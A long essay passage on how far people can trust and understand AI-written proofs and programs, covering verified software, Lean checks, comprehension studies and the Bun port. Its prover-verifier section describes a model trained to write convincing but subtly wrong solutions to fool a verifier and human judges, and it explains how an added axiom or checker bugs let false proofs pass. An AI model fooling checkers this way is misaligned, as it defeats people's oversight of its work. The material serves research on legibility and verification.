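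Small changes can also add up, which *Contract-Aware Rescue* calls theory drift. It describes a project on a controller for two water tanks, in which people used ChatGPT to explore proof strategies. The final version no longer fully matched the original task, but Isabelle accepted it (*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, 2026).

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a harder repair. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory that other programs no longer need. It groups objects by age and can collect the young ones without scanning the old ones. The original proof assumed that no old object ever points to a younger one, which is true if programs never modify an object after creating it. The new version had to allow modification. If a program changes an old object *x* so that it points to a young object *y*, a collector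 that does not scan *x* might delete *y* while the program still needs it. The new collector therefore records every pointer from an old object to a younger one, and the proof needs the invariant that this record is complete.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed this invariant and wrote the first formal version. Wang accepted it after checking that it described what the collector was meant to do. Codex worked for about 59 hours over 12 days and received 415 prompts from people. Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still required that no old object point to a younger one, so the proofs, though each was valid, together guaranteed nothing about the programs the new version was for.

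This was a single project that built on more than a year of human work, and Wang didn't measure whether Codex saved time. But the audit shows why somebody has to read the specifications even when a model writes the proofs.

### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Programmers with this theory can explain how the program relates to the activities it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how best to meet a new demand. Naur thought they could not fully document this theory, because it includes the ability to see which new problems resemble old ones.

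His main example was a compiler that a second group wanted to extend. The group had the full code, the documentation and advice from the original programmers, but it often proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers could see at once how to get the same result with what was already there. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought that a new team could not recover the theory from documents alone, and advised it to consider discarding the code and solving the problem afresh.

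If nobody understands a verified program any longer, its maintainers might manage without this theory, because they could change the specification and have an AI model write new code and a new proof. The idea of generating both together is older than today's models, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, presents it as a way to build larger verified systems. Naur also recommended starting again, but so that the new team would develop its own theory, which nobody does if a model rewrites the program each time.

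If the specification is right, this may not matter, because the checker confirms that the new code meets it. But somebody has to decide what to specify, and people often learn this while working on the proof. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the specification and another 200 in a more detailed version. About half of these changes corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design. People who leave the proof to a model may miss some mistakes like these.

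Users also depend on behaviour that the specification leaves out, such as speed or the absence of timing leaks. The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests on every code change, partly to check that the specification describes what they intended.

So Naur's argument seems to hold for the specification but not for all of the code. Maintainers who can regenerate a verified program may not need a theory of how it works inside, but they still need to know what it is for and why its specification is the way it is. For seL4, that is a smaller task than understanding all of the code, but it isn't trivial, because the specification is 4,900 lines long.

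### Should machine-written proofs go into Mathlib?

Mathematicians face a similar problem when they add a proof to a shared library. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues then did the same in 24 dimensions. In June 2025 Sidharth Hariharan, Viazovska and others launched a public project to formalise these proofs in Lean, in which volunteers could reserve small tasks. The start-up Math, Inc. then used its AI system, Gauss, to finish the eight-dimensional case. The mathematician Kit Yates writes in Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* (2026) that people supplied the overall plan and Gauss did in days what they had expected to take months.

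Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the published paper for the 24-dimensional case. Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, about 6% of Mathlib's length in late 2025.

Viazovska and her colleagues had already explained the mathematics, so this result isn't opaque in the way the Riemann hypothesis proof is. Whether the code belongs in Mathlib is a separate question. People can use the result without adding its proof to the library, because Lean users can import a theorem from another project.

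The argument for adding such code is that Mathlib still lacks a lot. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the building blocks for formalising proofs are missing in many areas. Formalising a major theorem produces some of them, and the next project would waste effort by making them again.

A system that only has to finish one proof has little reason to make its intermediate results reusable. Suppose a proof needs the maximum of a particular function on an interval. The system can prove that this function has a maximum, and Lean will accept the proof. A library needs the general theorem that every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, because the next user will have a different function. A person, or a model asked to do it, has to rewrite the special case as a general theorem, and a reviewer then has to judge whether the new version is the right one.

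Maintenance is the other objection. Mathlib's contributors often improve its definitions, and whoever changes one has to repair the proofs that break. With another 120,000 lines in the library, they would have to repair many proofs that nobody had written by hand. AI could probably do much of this repair work, because the theorems would stay the same and only the proof scripts would fail. AI would help less with a badly chosen definition, because other people's theorems may depend on it by the time anyone notices.

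It therefore seems reasonable to hold definitions and general lemmas to a higher standard than the proof of a theorem that nothing else uses. Even then, Mathlib's few maintainers could accept only a limited amount of machine-written code.

Hariharan's team also lost a planned undergraduate thesis project, in which a student would have formalised part of the proof. The student would have produced the code and also gained some of what Naur calls the theory, which a library can't replace. Hariharan and Math, Inc. now work together on formalising more of mathematics.

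### How well people know code that AI wrote for them

If programmers acquire Naur's theory by writing a program, they should understand code less well when a model has written it for them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java unaided and another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the participants to find them.

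| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

So the participants knew the generated code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. They produced it in about 15 minutes instead of 25, and took only half a minute longer to search it for errors. The model saved time on these tasks, but each involved a single method and the search took place in the same session, so the experiment can't show what happens months later in a large system. One participant admitted to barely checking the generated code: "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

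*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. These figures measure recall of a line, which is not the same as understanding a program.

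Other studies tested whether AI helps people understand existing code, and found little effect either way. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people with and without AI help scored almost the same on a four-point quiz, 3.22 and 3.23, though slower reactions suggested that those with AI were under more mental strain. Such high scores leave little room for AI to make a difference. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that programmers who used GitHub Copilot on an existing codebase worked faster but understood it no better.

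None of these studies followed people who later had to maintain the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer. Markus Borg and colleagues asked developers to extend code that others had written with AI help, and found no penalty. The evidence suggests that people understand AI-written code somewhat less well at first, but it doesn't yet show that this makes the code harder to maintain.

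### When output outgrows review

In July 2026, He and colleagues published a study of a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before the changes are added. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

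Output per active developer roughly doubled in ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

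The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which he and his colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure would miss many defects and any slow decline in maintainability. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Review is also one way a team shares its theory, in Naur's sense, and counting reversed changes doesn't measure that.

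Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations usually reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active users of AI may account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and that most were closed without an explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds, so people may work harder on AI-written code when they do review it.

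### The Bun port

Bun is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) is the main account of the project.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once, and Sumner merged it 11 days after it began. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, looking for reasons it might be wrong. Sumner checked that these reviews were catching real differences and read a lot of the code himself, but nobody could have read all of it closely in that time.

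People tested the new version but did not verify it. Bun already had a large test suite, written in a separate language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on every platform. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found a version number in his own copy that supports this.

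Sumner kept the design and translated the code almost line by line, so that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one. In Naur's terms, he tried to keep the team's theory of the program while replacing its text. This is a much safer use of AI than asking it to write a new program from a description, which is probably why one engineer was willing to merge so much code.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one, a line of Zig added a file to a list inside a call to `assert`, which checked the result, and the Rust version did the same inside `debug_assert!`. Zig always runs the code inside `assert`, but Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version it builds for users, so that version never added the file and part of the development server stopped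 working. The same code worked in the version developers use for debugging.

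## What a verified output can contain that nobody intended

A proof could have caught the file missing from Bun's list only if the specification had mentioned the list. A checker checks only what somebody wrote down, so it can accept results that differ from what people wanted. The formal statement may not mean what its author intended, the proof may depend on an extra assumption, or the screen may display a formula misleadingly. A proof can also contain material that the theorem doesn't need, and a program can do things that its specification doesn't mention.

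### Statements that miss the intention

According to Fermat's last theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. The system could "refute" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a proof checker would accept the refutation. People would notice this mistake at once, because they know the theorem is true and the refutation fits on one line.

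A less obvious case occurred in November 2025, when Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers *d*, called bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from a list of all the powers of each base, with each entry used at most once.

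The difficulty depends on whether the list includes 1, the zeroth power of each base. If it does, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and Brown's criterion solves the problem. Suppose sums of the entries so far include every number up to their total, *S*. If the next entry *x* is at most *S* + 1, adding it to those sums gives every number from *x* to *x* + *S*, leaving no gap after *S*.

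The entries always satisfy this condition. Take any entry *x* greater than 1. For a base *d*, the powers smaller than *x* add up to

1 + *d* + … + *dᵐ*⁻¹ = (*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1),

where *dᵐ* is the first power that is at least *x*. This total is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding these amounts for all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* is never more than one above the total of the smaller entries.

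Without the 1s, each base contributes one less to the total, and the argument fails. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of its terms equals 5 or 6. The bases also can't all share a common factor, because every sum would then be a multiple of it. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed this harder version in 1996 and proved it for 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle's proof doesn't settle the general case. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states the two versions as separate theorems.

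The easier version in the formal statement came from Erdős, not from a careless translation. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread begun by Nguyễn (2025), that Erdős had asked this version by itself in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed how easy this made the problem until Aristotle solved it.

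The solution was short enough that someone soon posted a brief version in ordinary language, and Bloom could tell that the problem was at the level of a mathematical competition. If the proof had been opaque, people might have kept believing that an AI system had solved a hard problem.

Aristotle also found a trivial proof of Erdős Problem 480, but this time the formal statement contained an error, according to the mathematician John Baez. Boris Alexeev, who used Aristotle on Problem 124, thinks faulty formal statements are the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. He said so in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread begun by Rute (2025).

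### Extra assumptions and misleading displays

Even when the statement is right, the proof may assume something it shouldn't. Niels Voss, another participant in that thread, recalls that some of the proofs published with the DeepSeek-Prover V2 model in April 2025 were invalid. Because of a bug in an old version of Lean, a failed search could insert `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, without a warning. The command `#print axioms` would have revealed the `sorry`.

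In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a picture of a very short "proof" of Fermat's last theorem, with the blue check marks that Lean shows beside a finished proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains the trick. The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string. If the piece starts far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's last theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

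The problem came from an axiom the tactic had added, not from the kernel. The axiom was that the compiled code's answer was right, and `#print axioms` listed it after Lean's three standard ones. So the check marks meant only that the theorem followed from a list of assumptions, one of which was false. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Honest users can also overlook such an axiom. Alexeev says he once posted proofs without realising they used `native_decide`.

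A correct formula can also mislead people when it leaves out information. Lean will prove

1/2 + 1/2 = 0

because, unless told otherwise, it reads these as natural numbers, for which division rounds down and 1/2 is 0. If the user specifies fractions, Lean will instead prove that the sum is 1, but its usual display doesn't show which kind of number a formula is about.

Freek Wiedijk proposed a test for misleading displays. A proof assistant should be able to read back any formula it has printed and get the same formula. He found that proof assistants often failed this test. The true statement about fractions above fails it in Lean. If someone copies 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 from the screen into a new file, Lean reads it as a false statement about natural numbers.

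### Material that the result doesn't need

AlphaProof began one Olympiad solution with a pointless induction on the number 12, and volunteers found that about 8% of the original Riemann hypothesis code was not used in the main theorems. Such material can't make a theorem false once the kernel has accepted it, because an unused lemma is just another true statement.

Building a Lean proof runs its tactics, which are programs that can perform arbitrary actions, according to Lean's manual. A library from a malicious author could therefore compromise a user's computer during the build, and later checks on that computer would provide little assurance.

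Extra code in a finished program can affect users every time it runs. Whether verification rules out such effects depends on the specification.

### Freedom in a verified sort

The sorting routine `isort` works on numbers, and two equal numbers are interchangeable. Now suppose that a routine sorts customer records by age, and that the specification again requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. If ten customers are 40 years old, their records can appear in any of

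10! = 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

orders. Since log₂ 3,628,800 is about 21.8, the specification leaves about 21.8 bits of choice, or nearly 22 yes-or-no decisions. A file with a hundred such groups leaves about 2,179 bits.

If someone adapts `isort` to compare customers' ages, it will keep customers of the same age in their original order, because `ins` puts a new item in front of the first one that is at least as large. The specification doesn't require this, but people who use the program may come to rely on it. If a maintainer later switches to a faster verified sort, the proof can still succeed even though customers of the same age now appear in a different order.

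If the specification also requires records with equal keys to keep their input order, every input has exactly one acceptable output, which solves this problem.

A specification that says exactly what a program must return still doesn't limit how long the program takes, which can matter for security. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret password of eight lowercase letters, one letter at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. It meets the specification "return true exactly when the two are equal". But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so someone who can measure the time accurately can work out the password one letter at a time. That takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, whereas there are about 209 billion possible passwords.

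A routine that always compares all eight letters meets the same specification without leaking this information. To rule out the first routine, the specification has to require that the program's steps not depend on the secret. CryptOpt's proofs don't give this guarantee.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in a study of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol so that clients get consistent answers even if messages arrive late. The researchers looked for bugs by reading the code and specifications, running tests, and simulating network and disk faults.

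| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server that discarded its old backup before safely saving the new one |
| Protocol | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in verified systems, including protocol bugs. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs in the corresponding code. Those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but verification seems to have prevented the kind of mistake it was meant to prevent.

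The linking code, called the shim layer, failed because it didn't provide something the verified code relied on. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer one.

One of the 11 bugs caused a crash inside code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each log entry that a recovering server has missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory set aside for them. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

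The bug in IronFleet's specification involved repeated requests. If a client sends "add 1" and gets no reply, it may send the message again, and the server should still add 1 only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this feature, and they added a comment to make this clear. Still, a programmer who heard that the system was verified could easily expect more than the proof guaranteed.

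### A verified compression program in 2026

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean program for compressing files, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. This theorem alone doesn't rule out a program that leaves the data unchanged in both directions. It also doesn't cover how the program handles a damaged or malicious file that it didn't produce.

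*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a verified program. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had Claude test the rest. Over about 19 hours, 16 programs ran the code more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs.

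One bug was in the code that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. The code accepted the size listed in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may write far more than that. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime worked correctly. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

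In both studies the proofs held up well, but the assumptions they relied on often failed. Someone deciding how far to trust a verified program therefore needs to know which parts the proof covers.

### What readers notice and miss

People who read a program can ask about behaviour that nobody thought to specify. Fonseca and colleagues knew that servers usually have to ignore repeated requests, so they could ask whether IronFleet's specification required this. It didn't, though they admit that the omission wasn't obvious to them at first.

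People can miss mistakes even in legible code. Chapar's developers wrote a test program, only a few lines long, in which one client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was there, but after confirming that the post said "Uploaded", it checked that the post wasn't empty. That second check could never fail, and the developers didn't notice the mistake.

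Experienced mathematicians also judge a proof by what Klowden and Tao call its "smell" before they check each step. They look for a clear strategy and an explanation of which steps resolve the main difficulties. This has been a useful guide because people who make serious mistakes usually show in other ways that they don't understand the subject. But AI-generated mathematics can look flawless and still contain an elementary error, such as a claim that all odd numbers are prime. Klowden and Tao also worry about "odorless" proofs, which are correct and look well written but give readers little insight.

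Lean would reject a proof that depended on every odd number being prime, but it doesn't check whether a comment is true or whether a lemma's name describes what the lemma states. A machine-written proof could have helpful-looking names and a convincing introduction that don't match the formal text, much as parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper didn't match its Lean code. A reader who trusts the explanation may understand the proof less well than one who knows the proof is opaque.

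### Comparator and the Lean community's standards

*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who claim to have proved something, asks whether the code compiles, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. In the 2025 thread on standards, Jason Rute said other axioms can be legitimate, for example to stand in for an important earlier result too hard to formalise, but he thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust.

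In May 2025 Rute asked for a tool that would report axioms reliably and compare a submitted proof with a reference statement. Comparator, which Lean's manual recommends for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, does this. Its trusted "challenge" file states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a submission passes only if it proves that theorem using only permitted axioms. According to Lean's *Comparator* page, users can run the nanoda checker as well as the official kernel.

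Comparator can reject the "proof" of Fermat's last theorem that uses an extra axiom, and any proof with a missing part. But it would accept a proof of the easy version of Erdős Problem 124 if the challenge file contained that version. The organisers of Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems therefore have people review each new problem and use Comparator to check the solutions.

Comparator also depends on the checkers it uses. According to The Lean Language Reference, the kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed on 28 July 2026 could let a false proof through even with Comparator. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but it had a different one, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker protects well against accidents, because two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but it protects less well against someone who knows a weakness in each.

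Timothy Chow pointed out in the 2025 thread that famous conjectures are the easier case. Many people have examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a lemma from an ordinary paper may have a formal statement that only its author has read. A referee has to compare that statement with the one in the paper, and may not know Lean. Careful reading of formal statements may therefore matter most for little-known results.

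### How reading can improve a specification

Software can help people find what a specification leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables randomly chosen pieces of a program and verifies it again. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require the disabled code. When they ran the tool on the relevant functions in IronFleet, it rediscovered the gap about repeated requests, after an average of 18 attempts for one function and about 8,000 for another. A person then has to decide whether the disabled code mattered, because a program may contain many things, such as messages for its developers, that no specification needs to mention. That decision is much easier if the code is legible.

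They also tested IronFleet's specification by combining it with the specification of a simple counter. They proved from the two that, after a single request to add 1, the counter could show any value. Nobody would want such a counter, so the proof exposed the problem without anyone having to read the server's code.

For a proof, these comparisons suggest reading the formal statement and its definitions first, and leaving the steps to independent checkers. Reading the steps may explain why the theorem is true, but adds little evidence that it is. For a program, people also need to examine the code around the verified part. Testing works well there, and the tests that Fonseca and colleagues built detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

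Readers are most useful when they notice a requirement missing from the specification. A maintainer who sees that the customer list depends on the order of equal records can specify that order, and the checker will then enforce it in every later version, including those nobody reads.

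## How opaque results are made readable, and at what cost

People can notice a missing requirement only in a program they can follow. Sometimes a readable version exists from the start, such as Hales's blueprint or the clear assembly that SLOTHY's users write. Otherwise somebody has to train the AI system to write more clearly, shorten its output, or work out an explanation afterwards, and any of these can reduce accuracy, lose detail or take extra time.

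### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level word problems, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did well on the model's output from before this training, but they became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

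To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. The larger one, the prover, is meant to write convincing solutions that are correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the deceptive ("sneaky") role. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. It stands in for a human reader, in the hope that people can check whatever a weak model can.

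In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains against it in both roles. Both models restart from their original state in the next round, but the verifier's training examples now include solutions from earlier provers, so it learns to spot the tricks that earlier verifiers missed.

The reward that worked best depends first on how convincing a solution is, then on whether it is correct. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 5, 3, 2 and 2, for an average of 3. The first solution is 2 above the average, so it earns +2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The other three don't beat the average, so each earns −1 even if it is correct. The deceptive prover would instead earn −2 for the first solution if it is correct and +2 if it is wrong. Training was less stable with a reward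 that put correctness first.

The deceptive prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw, such as turning "Anna has four more marbles than Ben" into an equation that gives Ben the extra four. People became worse at spotting these flaws, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may be unreliable. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge from round to round. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often.

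The more readable solutions were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

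Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if people accept it when it is right and aren't fooled by a similar one that is wrong. This definition is closer to "surveyable", since a judge can confirm every step without learning why anyone would take it. For a Lean proof, the kernel already checks the steps better than any person can. The experiment shows that training can keep a model's writing checkable, but it didn't test whether readers understood more. It also used school problems, which are very different from research mathematics, where the judge usually couldn't find the answer unaided.

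The legibility tax may arise partly because the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops a way to do it. One model solves the problem without having to make its solution readable, and a second, the translator, turns that solution into something the verifier can check. A deceptive translator, which argues for wrong answers, receives the correct answer in advance, because otherwise it would have to solve the problem to avoid arguing for the right one.

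The paper proves that if the verifier and translators reach an equilibrium, the honest translator conveys the solver's answer faithfully and the verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones. Real models can only approximate this equilibrium. In addition, the honest translator's goal is to argue convincingly for the solver's *answer*, so its explanation could differ from the solver's own reasoning, much as OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes theorem departed from its paper.

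### Is a shorter proof clearer?

If the output is already a Lean proof, people can change it more freely, because Lean will reject any mistake. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model to shorten such proofs. They thought this was needed because machine-written proofs can be very long. For example, the proof that ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote for the first problem at the 2025 Olympiad has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the version in ordinary language.

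No large collection of long proofs paired with good short ones existed, so the researchers had the model generate one. It proposed four shorter versions of each of 145,000 machine-written proofs. Lean discarded the invalid ones, and the researchers trained the model on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. After a few rounds of this, they ran the model repeatedly on each test proof, each time starting from the shortest valid version so far.

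| Proofs | Length before (tokens) | Length after | Reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 from the miniF2F test set | 334 on average | 75 | 87.9% on average |
| 75 from PutnamBench, a university contest set | 1,468 on average | 811 | 57.2% on average |
| Olympiad 2025, Problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| Olympiad 2025, Problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| Olympiad 2025, Problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
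| Olympiad 2025, Problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

Long proofs shrink less than short ones, so the average reduction overstates the benefit for the proofs that most need shortening. On PutnamBench, proofs shrank by 57% on average, but their total length fell by only about 45%. The proof of Problem 1 is still more than 20,000 tokens long after shortening.

Some of the removed steps are useless. Before the model starts, a simple program deletes every tactic that leaves the goal unchanged. The program wouldn't remove AlphaProof's induction on 12, which changes the goal and then restores it, so the model would have to find a replacement.

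But a proof can also become shorter by losing its explanation. For example, *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every *n* from 1 to 20. The shortest Lean proof of this may be just a command to try all twenty values. A longer proof would factor the expression as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1) and use the fact that, of three consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. The first proof scores better on length, but only the second explains the result and shows that the limit of 20 is unnecessary. Gu and colleagues found real cases in which the model shortened a proof by replacing a fast method with a brief command to check every case, which made the proof run much more slowly.

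Their measure ignores comments and doesn't penalise long names, so the model has no incentive to remove these aids or to add them. The experiments measured length and running time, not how well anyone understood the results. The readable version of the Riemann hypothesis proof is much longer than the compact one, which suggests that length is a poor guide to readability once the obvious waste has been removed.

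### Half a page out of 49

Software that shortens a proof has to return a complete proof, but a mathematician explaining one can leave most of it out. The best recent example is OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, from its 6 October 2026 release.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros that matter for the primes all have real parts below some fixed number less than 1, a weaker claim than the Riemann hypothesis, which puts their real parts at exactly 1/2. OpenAI's paper gives 7/8 as that number, so by symmetry none can have a real part below 1/8 either. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the region where zeros could lie to a road with eight equal lanes, with the two outermost now known to be empty. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a strip at the edge that narrowed further along the road.

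By 19 October the specialists Quanta had consulted broadly agreed that the proof was correct, but they didn't enjoy reading it. One of them, Radziwiłł, said that any mathematics journal would reject OpenAI's papers on the subject outright, according to Superinteressante. Yet he could reduce the 49-page argument to about half a page.

He could do this partly because he already knew the techniques. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, a blog post by kwnorton that relies on an account from Georgia Tech, reports that the proof drew on techniques Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier. Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of the ideas but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. Half a page is therefore enough for a reader who needs to know only which familiar techniques the proof uses and in what order,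 but a graduate student would need many of the omitted pages, in a better form.

A second manuscript, which people edited to make it more readable, proves the weaker bound of 11/12. The weaker bound may have allowed a simpler argument. If so, making the proof more readable involved accepting a less precise theorem.

### Asking the machine first

Some mathematicians use AI to prepare for reading a proof that AI wrote. Before reading the paper, Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model to explain the new ideas and the overall plan, then tries to fill in the details himself. Timothy Gowers asked ChatGPT to rewrite a long-winded argument as a conventional paper. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. While studying the counterexample, Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and had the chatbot check some of the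 calculations.

Kerr fills in the details himself, so he is likely to get stuck if the model describes a plan that doesn't work. Someone who only reads the explanation has no such check. The proof may also be wrong if Lean hasn't checked it. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some papers in the October release were later corrected or withdrawn.

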